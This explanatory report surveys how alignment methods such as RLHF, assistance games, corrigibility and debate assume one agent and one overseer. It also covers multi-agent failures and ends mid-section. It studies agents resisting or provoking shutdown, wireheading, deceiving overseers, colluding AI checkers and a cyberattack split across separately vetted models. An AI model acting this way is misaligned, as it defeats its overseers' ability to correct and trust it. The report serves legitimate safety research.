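# Single-agent and single-overseer assumptions in alignment techniques

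## Where the techniques assume one agent, one overseer and a fixed environment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values or intentions of someone else, whether a person, a company or a public body. Four families of technique are relevant here. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Reward modelling is the wider programme of learning an objective from people instead of writing one down. Corrigibility research is the attempt to design systems that accept correction and shutdown. Scalable oversight covers methods for judging work that the judge could not have produced alone.

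Most of the founding papers describe one AI system that acts, one person who judges or corrects it, and a world that follows fixed rules. Deployment is often more complicated, since a company may run thousands of instances of one model for customers who want different things and who may change their habits in response. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions. A *principal* is a person or body whose aims the agent should serve. An *overseer* is whoever judges, grades, corrects or stops the agent. In the founding papers, one person is often both principal and overseer, but a contractor who grades answers for an AI company is an overseer and not the principal.

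### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical score, the reward. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

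The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as its first example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The transition rule is the physics of heating and cooling. The thermostat can change the temperature but not how fast the room loses heat.

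The environment is fixed in the sense that P(s′ | s, a) does not depend on what anybody has learned. The model can include a flatmate who opens the window when the heater runs, but only as a part of the environment that always reacts in the same way. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the framework treats any other agent as part of the environment and therefore as "fixed in their behavior". The remedy was the Markov game, in which each agent has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do.

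Littman also tested how much the difference matters, using a two-player football game on a four-by-five grid. He trained one policy by Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, against an opponent that moved at random. The policy won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the frozen policy won none of 5,500 games. A policy trained by minimax-Q, a variant that plans for the worst possible opponent, won 37.5% against its own challenger. Littman attributed the shortfall from an even score to incomplete training. The Q-learning policy had no chance in principle against its challenger, because Q-learning looks for deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

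### RLHF and the single reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave RLHF its modern form. The goal was to train agents on tasks, such as a simulated backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward function. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better of each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the agent trains to score well on the network's predictions. These steps run side by side, so the reward model keeps learning from the agent's latest behaviour. Experiments with real human feedback took between half an hour and five hours of human time. In Lambert's description of RLHF for language models, developers start from a model that can already follow instructions, collect comparisons of its answers, fit a reward model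 and optimise against it, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process, alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for output A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

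The reward r has no index for the person judging, so it assumes a single overseer. Suppose 70 of 100 comparisons favour A over B. The best-fitting lead for A is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether one person wavers or 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. Christiano and colleagues wrote of "a human overseer", although their feedback came from contractors. They allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, but this correction treats a stray answer as noise and cannot represent it as a different person's considered view.

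The assumptions of one agent and a fixed environment are easy to miss. The reward model scores the output of one policy and has no input for what other agents are doing. The language-model version hardly has an environment. Lambert notes that the standard setup has no state transitions. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the model answers, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. Any effect the answer has on what the user asks next, or what the user wants, doesn't change the score. Developers can model longer conversations as problems of several steps, but that is an addition to the basic recipe.

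### Reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into a general research programme. It splits alignment into learning what to achieve, from a user's feedback, and learning how to achieve it, by reinforcement learning. The feedback can include comparisons, demonstrations and examples of goal states. The programme assumes that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For tasks too complex for the user to judge unaided, the paper proposes *recursive* reward modelling, in which agents trained earlier help the user evaluate the next one.

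This paper discusses the problem "in the context of aligning a single agent to a single user". Leike and colleagues use the term "preference payload" for the questions of whose preferences should count and how to trade one user's off against another's, which they set aside as important but out of scope. They claim that the method does not depend on the answers, provided people can supply enough feedback. Other agents appear in the paper as helpers in the recursive scheme and also as a hazard, since its list of failures includes an agent that creates further, possibly unaligned, agents to pursue its goals. In both cases there is still only one user.

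### The assistance game

A formal model of one person and one helper underlies much of this work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know what that reward is and has to infer it from what the human does. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Formally, it has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that depends on both players' actions, and a parameter θ, visible only to the human, that determines the reward. Christiano and colleagues describe their method, RLHF, as an instance of this game in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

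In an example from the original paper, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Fifty of each is always worth 50, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot should make only paperclips when its estimate of θ is above 5/9 and only staples when it is below 4/9. For a human with θ = 0.52, making two paperclips in the first round is worth 1.04, and making one of each is worth 1. But if the robot reads two paperclips as a strong preference, it will make 90 more, worth 46.8 to this human, instead of the mixed batch worth 50. The human therefore does better to give up 0.04 and make one of each, which teaches the robot to make the mixed batch, although the rules of the game don't specify any teaching.

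The whole model depends on there being one θ, the human's reward parameters. The definition includes one human, calls the reward parameters "static", and fixes the transition rule. The human is a player who can respond to the robot, so the model is less rigid than a Markov decision process that treats the human as part of the environment's dynamics, but what the human wants cannot change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker, and the saving in computation depends on θ being the only private information in the game.

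They named a group of humans with competing objectives as an interesting extension. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* and found that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, so people may gain by misleading the robot about their preferences. The original form, with one human and one assistant, remains in use. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales it up to roughly 10^400 possible values of θ, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) refines how the two players interpret each other.

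### Corrigibility

An agent that maximises almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would achieve less of that objective afterwards. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems.

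Soares and colleagues studied shutdown in a simple model where the agent acts, the programmers choose whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. Its utility function rewards ordinary work if the button is not pressed and shutting down if it is. They proved that if shutting down is rewarded too little, the agent will sacrifice some utility to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If it is rewarded too much, the agent will do the same to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly on purpose. The off-switch game, in which an agent chooses to act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off, later addressed the same problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the requirement without the button. In specified circumstances, the agent must shut down on request and not try to prevent the request, and otherwise it must pursue its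 goals competently.

The 2015 paper refers to "the programmers" in the plural but models them as one person, with one utility function and one button. The model cannot represent a programmer who objects when another presses the button, and the chance of a press depends only on the agent's first action. The one-agent assumption is looser here than in RLHF, because the utility function must lead the agent to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. This requirement does not cover agents that it meets but did not build. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later proved that a suitably ordered set of utilities satisfies most of the Soares criteria for one assistant over a single step.

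### Scalable oversight

All the methods so far need an overseer who can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where the overseer may not be able to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. The 2026 paper finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

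The main proposals differ in where the help comes from. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises iterated amplification as building a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two agents argue before a judge who picks the winner.

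Debate deliberately drops the one-agent assumption but keeps the single judge. In the theoretical analysis, that judge is a fixed procedure that does not change as the debaters improve. Debate also assumes that the two agents play a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues also discuss versions with more agents.

### Nash equilibrium

With two agents, "the best policy" is no longer well defined, because how well a policy does depends on what the other agent does. Game theory's usual substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Rock, paper, scissors is an example. The entries below, which follow Littman, are the agent's payoffs, and the opponent's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

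| | Agent: rock | Agent: paper | Agent: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent: rock** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Opponent: paper** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Opponent: scissors** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

No cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the agent plays rock and the opponent plays paper, the agent would rather switch to scissors, then the opponent would rather switch to rock, and the cycle continues. The equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Against an opponent who does that, every strategy earns 0 on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

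The concept matters for debate because Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. But the definition of a Nash equilibrium only requires stability against one player changing strategy, and doesn't cover what happens when two change together. Learning agents may also never reach an equilibrium. Littman warned that two Q-learners training against each other can both stop learning too early.

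### Three assumptions, and why copies strain the first

A technique can drop one of the three assumptions and keep the others. *One agent* means that the result concerns a single AI system's behaviour. *One overseer* means that there is a single source of judgement or correction, or that several people act as if they were one. *Fixed environment* means that neither the rules of the setting nor the preferences of the people in it change in response to the agent. The first and last assumptions overlap, because a second learning agent is part of the first agent's environment and adapts to it. But an environment can also react without a second AI, as when readers' tastes shift towards what a recommendation system shows them.

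Agents are harder to count than overseers because developers can run many instances of the same model. Two instances share their weights, so they tend to have the same skills, habits and blind spots, but they can also have different instructions, see different information and act at the same moment without knowing what the other is doing. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) propose a test called operational separation. Units count as several systems if each has a lot of bandwidth between its own sensors, processors and actuators, and comparatively little to the other units. By that test, two chatbots that exchange short messages are two systems, however similar they are internally. Critch and Krueger say that treating such a group as a single agent, though tempting, hides the work of dividing up responsibilities and balancing each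 unit's autonomy against the functioning of the whole.

This report counts two running instances of a model as two agents unless the text says otherwise. This convention does not settle how a copy will behave. RLHF grades a model responding alone, and whether the result holds for a team of copies has to be tested. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that the trained properties do not automatically carry over. Debate also relies on copies, since it trains through self-play and the same model may argue both sides.

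### Four cases of delegation

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation and sort it by how many there are of each, with the humans first:

- *Single/single*: one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system.
- *Single/multi*: one stakeholder delegates to several systems, as when a firm runs a fleet of agents for a single purpose.
- *Multi/single*: several stakeholders share one system.
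- *Multi/multi*: several stakeholders delegate to several systems.

An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is organised well enough that an AI system could model it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when that is so. Their stakeholders are what this report calls principals, so their grid does not line up exactly with the three assumptions. For example, a company with a thousand graders is one principal with many overseers. The grid also has no axis for whether the environment reacts. In 2020 they judged that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had concentrated on the single/single case.

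They divide successful delegation into three human abilities. *Comprehension* is understanding how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is conveying to it what it should do. *Control* is keeping or regaining command when comprehension and instruction have broken down, for instance by shutting the system off. RLHF and reward modelling are mostly methods of instruction, and corrigibility belongs to control. Scalable oversight involves both comprehension and instruction, since a judge who understands an answer better can also give a better training signal. The division is useful because changing the number of agents or overseers can affect the three abilities differently. For example, adding a second principal immediately complicates instruction, even if everyone still understands the system and agrees on when to stop it.

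### Three verdicts

Dropping an assumption can have one of three outcomes for each result. The result *extends unchanged* if the same premises still lead to the same conclusion. It *extends under a stated condition* if the conclusion needs an extra premise that someone can write down and check. It *fails* if a counterexample or an experiment shows that the conclusion is false in the wider setting. A missing proof does not count as a failure, and some questions are still open.

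The papers above contain an example of each. Irving and colleagues considered debaters who carry information over from past debates, and argued that their result still holds, because every debate is zero-sum and so optimal play doesn't change. Every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomises. In Littman's two-player zero-sum games, this remains true if the players take turns, but it can fail if they move simultaneously, as in rock, paper, scissors. Every Markov decision process also has a policy that no other policy beats from any starting state. Many Markov games have no such policy, because the ranking of policies changes with the opponent.

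## The case for solving the one-agent, one-overseer problem first

Many alignment researchers deliberately start with one AI system and one person. The fullest record of their reasons is an argument between Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on RLHF, and Andrew Critch, co-author of ARCHES. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored research fields on how much they would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, and gave preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, 1 out of 10. Christiano objected in the comments, and the two continued arguing under two more of Critch's posts in 2021. Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain even if every AI system did what its user wanted, but he disputed Critch's claim that alignment research is generally unhelpful for survival.

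### The simple case is part of every harder one

The central problem in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) 2015 research agenda was aligning a single agent with a single principal. Critch's *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021) describes this problem as a conceptually simple starting point. Critch writes that any good mathematics degree teaches students to approach a confusing subject through its simplest non-trivial example.

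The harder cases also include the simple one. If a thousand people each have an AI system, somebody has to get each system to follow its instructions. If nobody can, a fair rule for dividing authority among those people achieves nothing, because the systems won't follow it. Christiano argued more practically that AI systems may end up trying to do things no one wants, which could be very bad once they are much more competent than people. Developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to build systems like that.

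This makes the simple case necessary, but that doesn't mean an extra researcher should work on it. Critch replied that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their systems reliable and responsive to users. He also thought outside help could backfire, since in his view companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so research on reliability mostly brings the release date forward. *Summary of AI research considerations for human existential safety* records the same worry in ARCHES, that solving some single/single problems could speed up the deployment of powerful AI.

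In Christiano's model, a company might, for example, ship a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If research makes reliability easier to achieve, the company might ship with 6 for reliability and 4 for speed instead of 4 and 6, and the public gets a safer product. In Critch's model, by contrast, the company ships sooner but at the same reliability. Neither man had data, and they agreed to leave the question open, partly because nondisclosure agreements cover much of the evidence about company policy.

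Christiano also questioned whether commercial incentives would be enough. Customers and boards will often be content with a system that appears to do a good job, so the market may stop paying for alignment well before systems are safe. Because research fields grow slowly, a few people who start early can also make a large difference, even if companies spend heavily later. This is a good response to the point about incentives, but it doesn't address the point about release dates.

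### Some failures serve nobody

Three of the hardest problems in alignment look much the same whoever the principal is: specifying values, or turning what somebody wants into something a machine can pursue; wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was supposed to measure; and deception of the overseer. An AI system that wireheads, for example, is as useless to a parliament as to a single customer. Leike and colleagues separated the technical problem from the choice of principal when they set aside the "preference payload", the question of whose preferences the agent should be aligned with. Christiano told Critch that he prioritises "win-wins", especially reducing the risk of catastrophes in which no one gets what they want.

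There was also a political reason to start with one agent and one overseer. According to Critch, influential people avoided discussing many principals and many agents because they didn't want to provoke companies and states into fighting over whose values AI would serve. Critch sometimes did the same. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who recalled that the field once had a fragile sense of common purpose, which Yudkowsky had to defend whenever someone asked "Friendly to who?" ("Friendly AI" was an early name for aligned AI.) By 2021, Critch thought the reason for avoiding the topic no longer applied, since the competition had already started and silence on a few internet forums would not stop it.

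Christiano disputed part of this history. He thought alignment researchers did a lot of work on how conflict could stop everyone from getting what they want, but little arguing about who should have power. He roughly estimated that under 2% of papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, dealt with several AIs, compared with 10–20% of the work in his own community. Critch accepted this comparison but said it was the wrong one. He was comparing the community with the people most skilled at shifting the balance of power, who in his view will shape the future.

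The argument from shared problems holds only if a developer can build the method first and choose the target later. That is plausible for wireheading and deception, but less so for specifying values, because a group may have no consistent ranking of outcomes to specify. Critch also doubted that even one system's alignment can be defined independently of its social context, such as the bargaining positions of other stakeholders.

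Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. One multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. As a forecast, this would assume that a million possible failures are independent and that any one of them is fatal, so it is better read as a warning against treating almost-aligned systems as fully aligned. Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment, but he objected that the AI systems in Critch's examples were nowhere near the borderline.

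### Aligned AIs as advisers and negotiators

AI systems that truly served their users could warn them about approaching conflicts, draft agreements and help design better institutions. Critch's 2020 post had described using alignment directly to make the world safer as essentially a plan to take over the world. Christiano said that he also opposed such plans, but that helping people negotiate is not one of them. He expected AIs that represent individual people to take part in markets and democracies, much as people do now. He did not assume that one AI would dominate, and said he mostly disagreed with that picture.

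Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who joined the discussion, made the argument most concisely. People with aligned AIs can delegate the design of cooperative AIs to them. Even AIs that start out uncooperative have a reason to make themselves cooperative, provided they see some chance that the others will do the same. Kosoy wrote that solving the single/single problem would therefore plausibly solve cooperation as well, but that more research was needed.

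Critch replied to Christiano that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might hasten a destructive outcome. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) illustrates this with a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than regulators can follow, until their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. Eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. The story ends the same way when Critch retells it with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep pace. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps.

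Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't sit down with the board and explain where things were heading. In Critch's version, the board has told its automated chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch called such a system highly aligned because it follows the board's instruction. Christiano considers an AI that keeps its principal happy with each decision while drifting away from what the principal really wants to be a standard example of misalignment.

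The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means, and the definition affects the argument. If it means following instructions, alignment is easier to achieve, but the Production Web can still happen. If it means doing what the board would want if it fully understood the consequences, the chief executive will warn the board and look for a deal, but researchers must meet a much higher standard before the argument applies.

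They also disagreed about the strength of competition. Critch feared that organisations with no aim except growth would outcompete those that spend resources on human welfare. Christiano thought the cost of looking after people was too small for that to happen. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the loss is only about 31%, which helps his case.

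Critch answered that the growth-seekers would cooperate across borders better than the societies they came from. Christiano asked for an example, because an American manufacturer that gives its methods to Chinese rivals does worse than one that sells them, and it was unclear why competition would favour the firm that gave them away. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. This example shows that such deals are possible, but not that companies would make them more easily than governments would.

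The researcher Carl Shulman thought that governments would act to prevent human extinction, and would have the motive and power to do so, as long as their AI advisers did not lie to them about its approach. In his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced more than $54 trillion of a world total above $130 trillion, and their share of the AI and computing industries was even larger. Critch was less confident. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power.

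Another commenter described how a war could start without reckless leaders or badly misaligned AIs. Leaders overestimate their systems' skill at military bargaining and delegate to them. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, and then the threats go off. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems so bad at forecasting the result. But Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Torges (2021) goes further, arguing that aligning AI systems is not enough to address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them, and that people cannot safely leave the solution to the systems themselves.

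When aligned AIs arrive may matter more than how well they bargain. They can help only if they arrive before competition has done its damage and people act on their advice. Shulman was sceptical of technical research on multi-agent learning because smart, aligned systems could do it later, and because the more important coordination problems seemed to come earlier, between humans, while the technology was still in development. His second reason is also a problem for the argument that aligned AIs will handle coordination, since AIs that don't yet exist can't help with the race to build them. Torges likewise wants developers to do the coordinating, because he thinks they are better placed to do it than the more far-sighted agents that come after them.

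### Treating a group as one principal

Christiano responded to the problem of many principals by arguing that societies already have ways for many people to act as one decision-maker. A company acts through its board, an electorate acts through a vote, and a court can rule on disputes over what an agreement requires. The AI system then receives one instruction, and the single/single methods apply. Christiano asked which plausible technique for aligning AI with an individual would be unavailable to a firm or a government, and nobody in the discussion named one.

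But the instruction has to represent the group. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a corporate board keeps a company aligned with some interests of some people, while European Union regulation aligns it with different interests of different people. One commenter noted that even shareholders can lose out, since a company may raise its share price by doing things that poison them. Kosoy worried about the interface through which the group gives the AI its decision. With only a few powerful AIs, anyone who hijacked that interface would gain enormous power, and somebody would still have to decide how to combine everyone's wishes. Christiano was not proposing to automate that step, and he thought it unlikely, and probably undesirable, that an AI-run voting procedure would replace the state.

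The group also has to decide quickly enough. Critch expected a world of AI systems to move too fast for people to monitor, and doubted that existing legal norms could keep it stable. He wanted computer scientists to work on social choice, the theory of how groups combine preferences, so that algorithms could help hold other algorithms to account. Christiano agreed that the legal system might not be adequate. He proposed improving institutions directly and making AI better at the tasks that help guide society. He ranked both among the most important work anyone could do, but didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

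Critch's most direct reply was that an AI system has to fit into society as well as serve someone in it. He argued that it should be transparent and that outsiders should be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise they will fight over what it is doing, even if it faithfully follows its company's board. This is a gap in the case for starting with a single overseer, since a company can be a coherent principal and still be in conflict with everyone else. Groups also issue conflicting commands, which raises separate problems for corrigibility. Christiano can answer that governments exist to settle conflicts between a company and outsiders, but that returns to the question of whether governments can keep up.

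### Would progress on coordination solve alignment?

*Solving coordination won't solve alignment*, a recent post on the blog Inspecting Intelligence, defends putting alignment first. It responds to a claim on social media that an advanced AI would have to solve alignment in order to coordinate many agents. The post argues that AIs can get nearly all the benefits of coordination without solving either of alignment's two core problems: shaping what a new mind ends up wanting and overseeing a mind more capable than oneself.

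An AI that hands out subtasks to copies of itself can use ordinary oversight to deal with differences in their behavior, because it is at least as smart as they are. Unrelated AIs can use the methods that humans use with strangers, such as reputations and laws, and may also have tools that people lack, such as cryptographic proof of what code another agent is running. But an AI that builds a successor smarter than itself faces the same problem that humans face now. Even then, the post argues, it would only work on alignment if it had stable goals that it wanted the successor to keep. A system that just follows instructions would build the successor without caring whether it was aligned. The post considers this kind of system at least as likely as one that guards its goals, but calls the estimate highly uncertain.

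If that is right, teams of AIs could become very good at working together while nobody learns how to give an AI the right goals. This supports working on the single/single problem early, because progress elsewhere won't solve it as a by-product. It does not show that progress on alignment would lead to coordination. *Alignment is not all you need* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts coordination first among the problems that would remain even if researchers solved alignment perfectly. The two posts are compatible, but people who accept both could safely leave coordination until second only if they had reason to expect aligned AIs to arrive in time to handle it.

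## The case that results for one agent do not carry over to many

A property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member has it. If every brick in a wall is red, the wall is red, but a wall of bricks that each weigh less than 3 kg weighs far more than 3 kg. Neither Christiano nor Critch thought that aligned systems guarantee a good outcome together. But the closer alignment comes to composing, the safer it is to postpone studying groups of agents. The researchers in this section argue that alignment doesn't compose, and that a world of well-aligned systems could still go badly for everyone. A similar doubt applies to corrigibility, since agents that each accept shutdown may not accept it as a group.

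### Harmful processes that no agent drives

Critch's Production Web story, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is an example of a robust agent-agnostic process, an idea he introduces with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, since the group still arrives when people at the front and back swap places. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles explain the outcome better than particular agents do. To explain a market failure, he would look at whether there are monopolies or unions and where regulation applies, as well as what individual firms might do.

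To keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that person to leave the group. Critch thinks that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system might not stop a harmful process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all the systems face. In the Production Web, the main condition is competitive pressure.

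His "Flash War" story has the same structure. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate any attacker along with its allies. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, because both countries still rely on answering threats with threats.

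These stories are not evidence that such processes are strong enough to overwhelm aligned agents, which is what Christiano disputed. Critch also claims less than the stories might suggest. He accepts that more accurate detectors would make the war less likely. He compares explanations based on agents and those based on processes to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. He thinks it is valuable and "arguably necessary" both to give every agent a strong preference against marginalising humans and to reduce the competitive pressure. He adds that some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as a proposed market in which regulators compete to offer better solutions to AI risks.

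### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses two criteria to classify the ways groups of agents can fail: what the agents want, and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents have the same goal and still fail to reach it together. Agents have the same goal in this sense if they succeed or fail together, as teammates do, which excludes two people competing for a single prize. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this failure by fine-tuning two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unspecialised models. Each rule was good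 on its own, but the two were incompatible. The models are now several generations old, and the test almost guaranteed a clash, so the result shows that this kind of failure is possible but is little evidence of how often it will happen.

*Conflict* happens when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal, meaning that at least one of them could have done better without hurting the others. This definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfishing. *Collusion* happens when agents cooperate in a setting where people want them to compete. One of the report's case studies is about pricing algorithms at German petrol stations.

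Aligning each agent with its owner doesn't directly solve any of these problems. It can't settle which side of the road they should all drive on. In a conflict, a better-aligned agent represents its owner's side more faithfully. When pricing algorithms collude, the owners may be pleased while their customers lose. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as capabilities improve, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want.

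They give two further reasons why testing agents one at a time is not enough. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound when systems depend on each other. A group can also do things that no member can do alone. For example, somebody could divide a cyberattack into steps and give each step to a different model, even if every model had passed its own safety evaluation. The same worry applies to safety methods in which one AI checks another, since these can fail if the two collude.

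The argument depends on what "aligned" means. Hammond and colleagues use the term in a "thin" sense, in which an aligned system does what its principal wants. Some writers use a "thick" sense, in which the system must also be good or beneficial. A petrol-pricing algorithm that colludes against customers could be aligned in the thin sense but would hardly count as aligned in the thick sense. The claim that alignment doesn't carry over from single agents to groups is therefore easiest to defend in the thin sense, which is also the more common one. When principals' interests are completely opposed, no agent can make everyone better off, but Hammond and colleagues think such cases are fairly rare. They worry more about the many situations in which well-meaning people are drawn into conflict even though they could gain from cooperating.

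### Two cars and one fast road

A small example shows how this can happen without any error. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, describe two self-driving cars that can each take the autobahn or a slower beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 and the beachfront 2, but congestion costs each car 3 if both take the autobahn and 2 if both take the beachfront. In the original example the passengers' preferences differ from the cars'. Suppose instead that each car wants exactly what its owner wants. The payoffs, with car 1's first, are then:

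| | Car 2: autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If car 2 takes the autobahn, car 1 gets 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. If car 2 takes the beachfront, car 1 gets 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. So car 1 should take the autobahn whatever car 2 does, and the same reasoning applies to car 2. Both cars take the autobahn on every trip, and each owner gets 3.

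If the cars took turns on the autobahn, each owner would get 6 on one trip and 2 on the next, an average of 4. That is 1 more per trip than each owner gets now, even though each car already serves its owner as well as it can, given what the other does. No fixed choice of roads is better for both owners on a single trip, because whoever takes the beachfront gets 2 instead of 3. For both to gain, the owners need an arrangement such as a rota or a coin toss.

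A payment could also remove the conflict. If the driver on the autobahn pays the driver on the beachfront 2, each ends up with 4, and neither gains by switching roads. The drivers still have to agree on who takes which road, so a coordination problem remains.

More alignment work on either car would not help. A car that took the beachfront for the common good would cut its owner's payoff from 3 to 2, and only the other owner would benefit.

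### Measuring alignment and cooperation separately

The cars are playing what Sourbut and colleagues call a delegation game, in which several principals each have one agent and only the agents act. Each outcome has one set of utilities for the agents, which determines how they behave, and another for the principals, which determines how good the result is for people. *Welfare* is the average utility. The highest welfare the two cars can reach is 4. The *ideal* welfare is 6, which would require each car to have the autobahn to itself at the same time.

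The model has four measures, each running from 0 to 1. The scores below are for two cars that both take the autobahn.

| Measure | What it compares | Two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | 1 |
| Individual capability | An agent's result with the best and worst it could get, given what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with total welfare | 1/3 |
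| Collective capability | The group's welfare with its worst equilibrium and its best attainable welfare | 0 |

Individual alignment requires a way to compare utilities. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which options they prefer. Sourbut and colleagues therefore shift and rescale each set of utilities to a standard form before measuring the distance between them:

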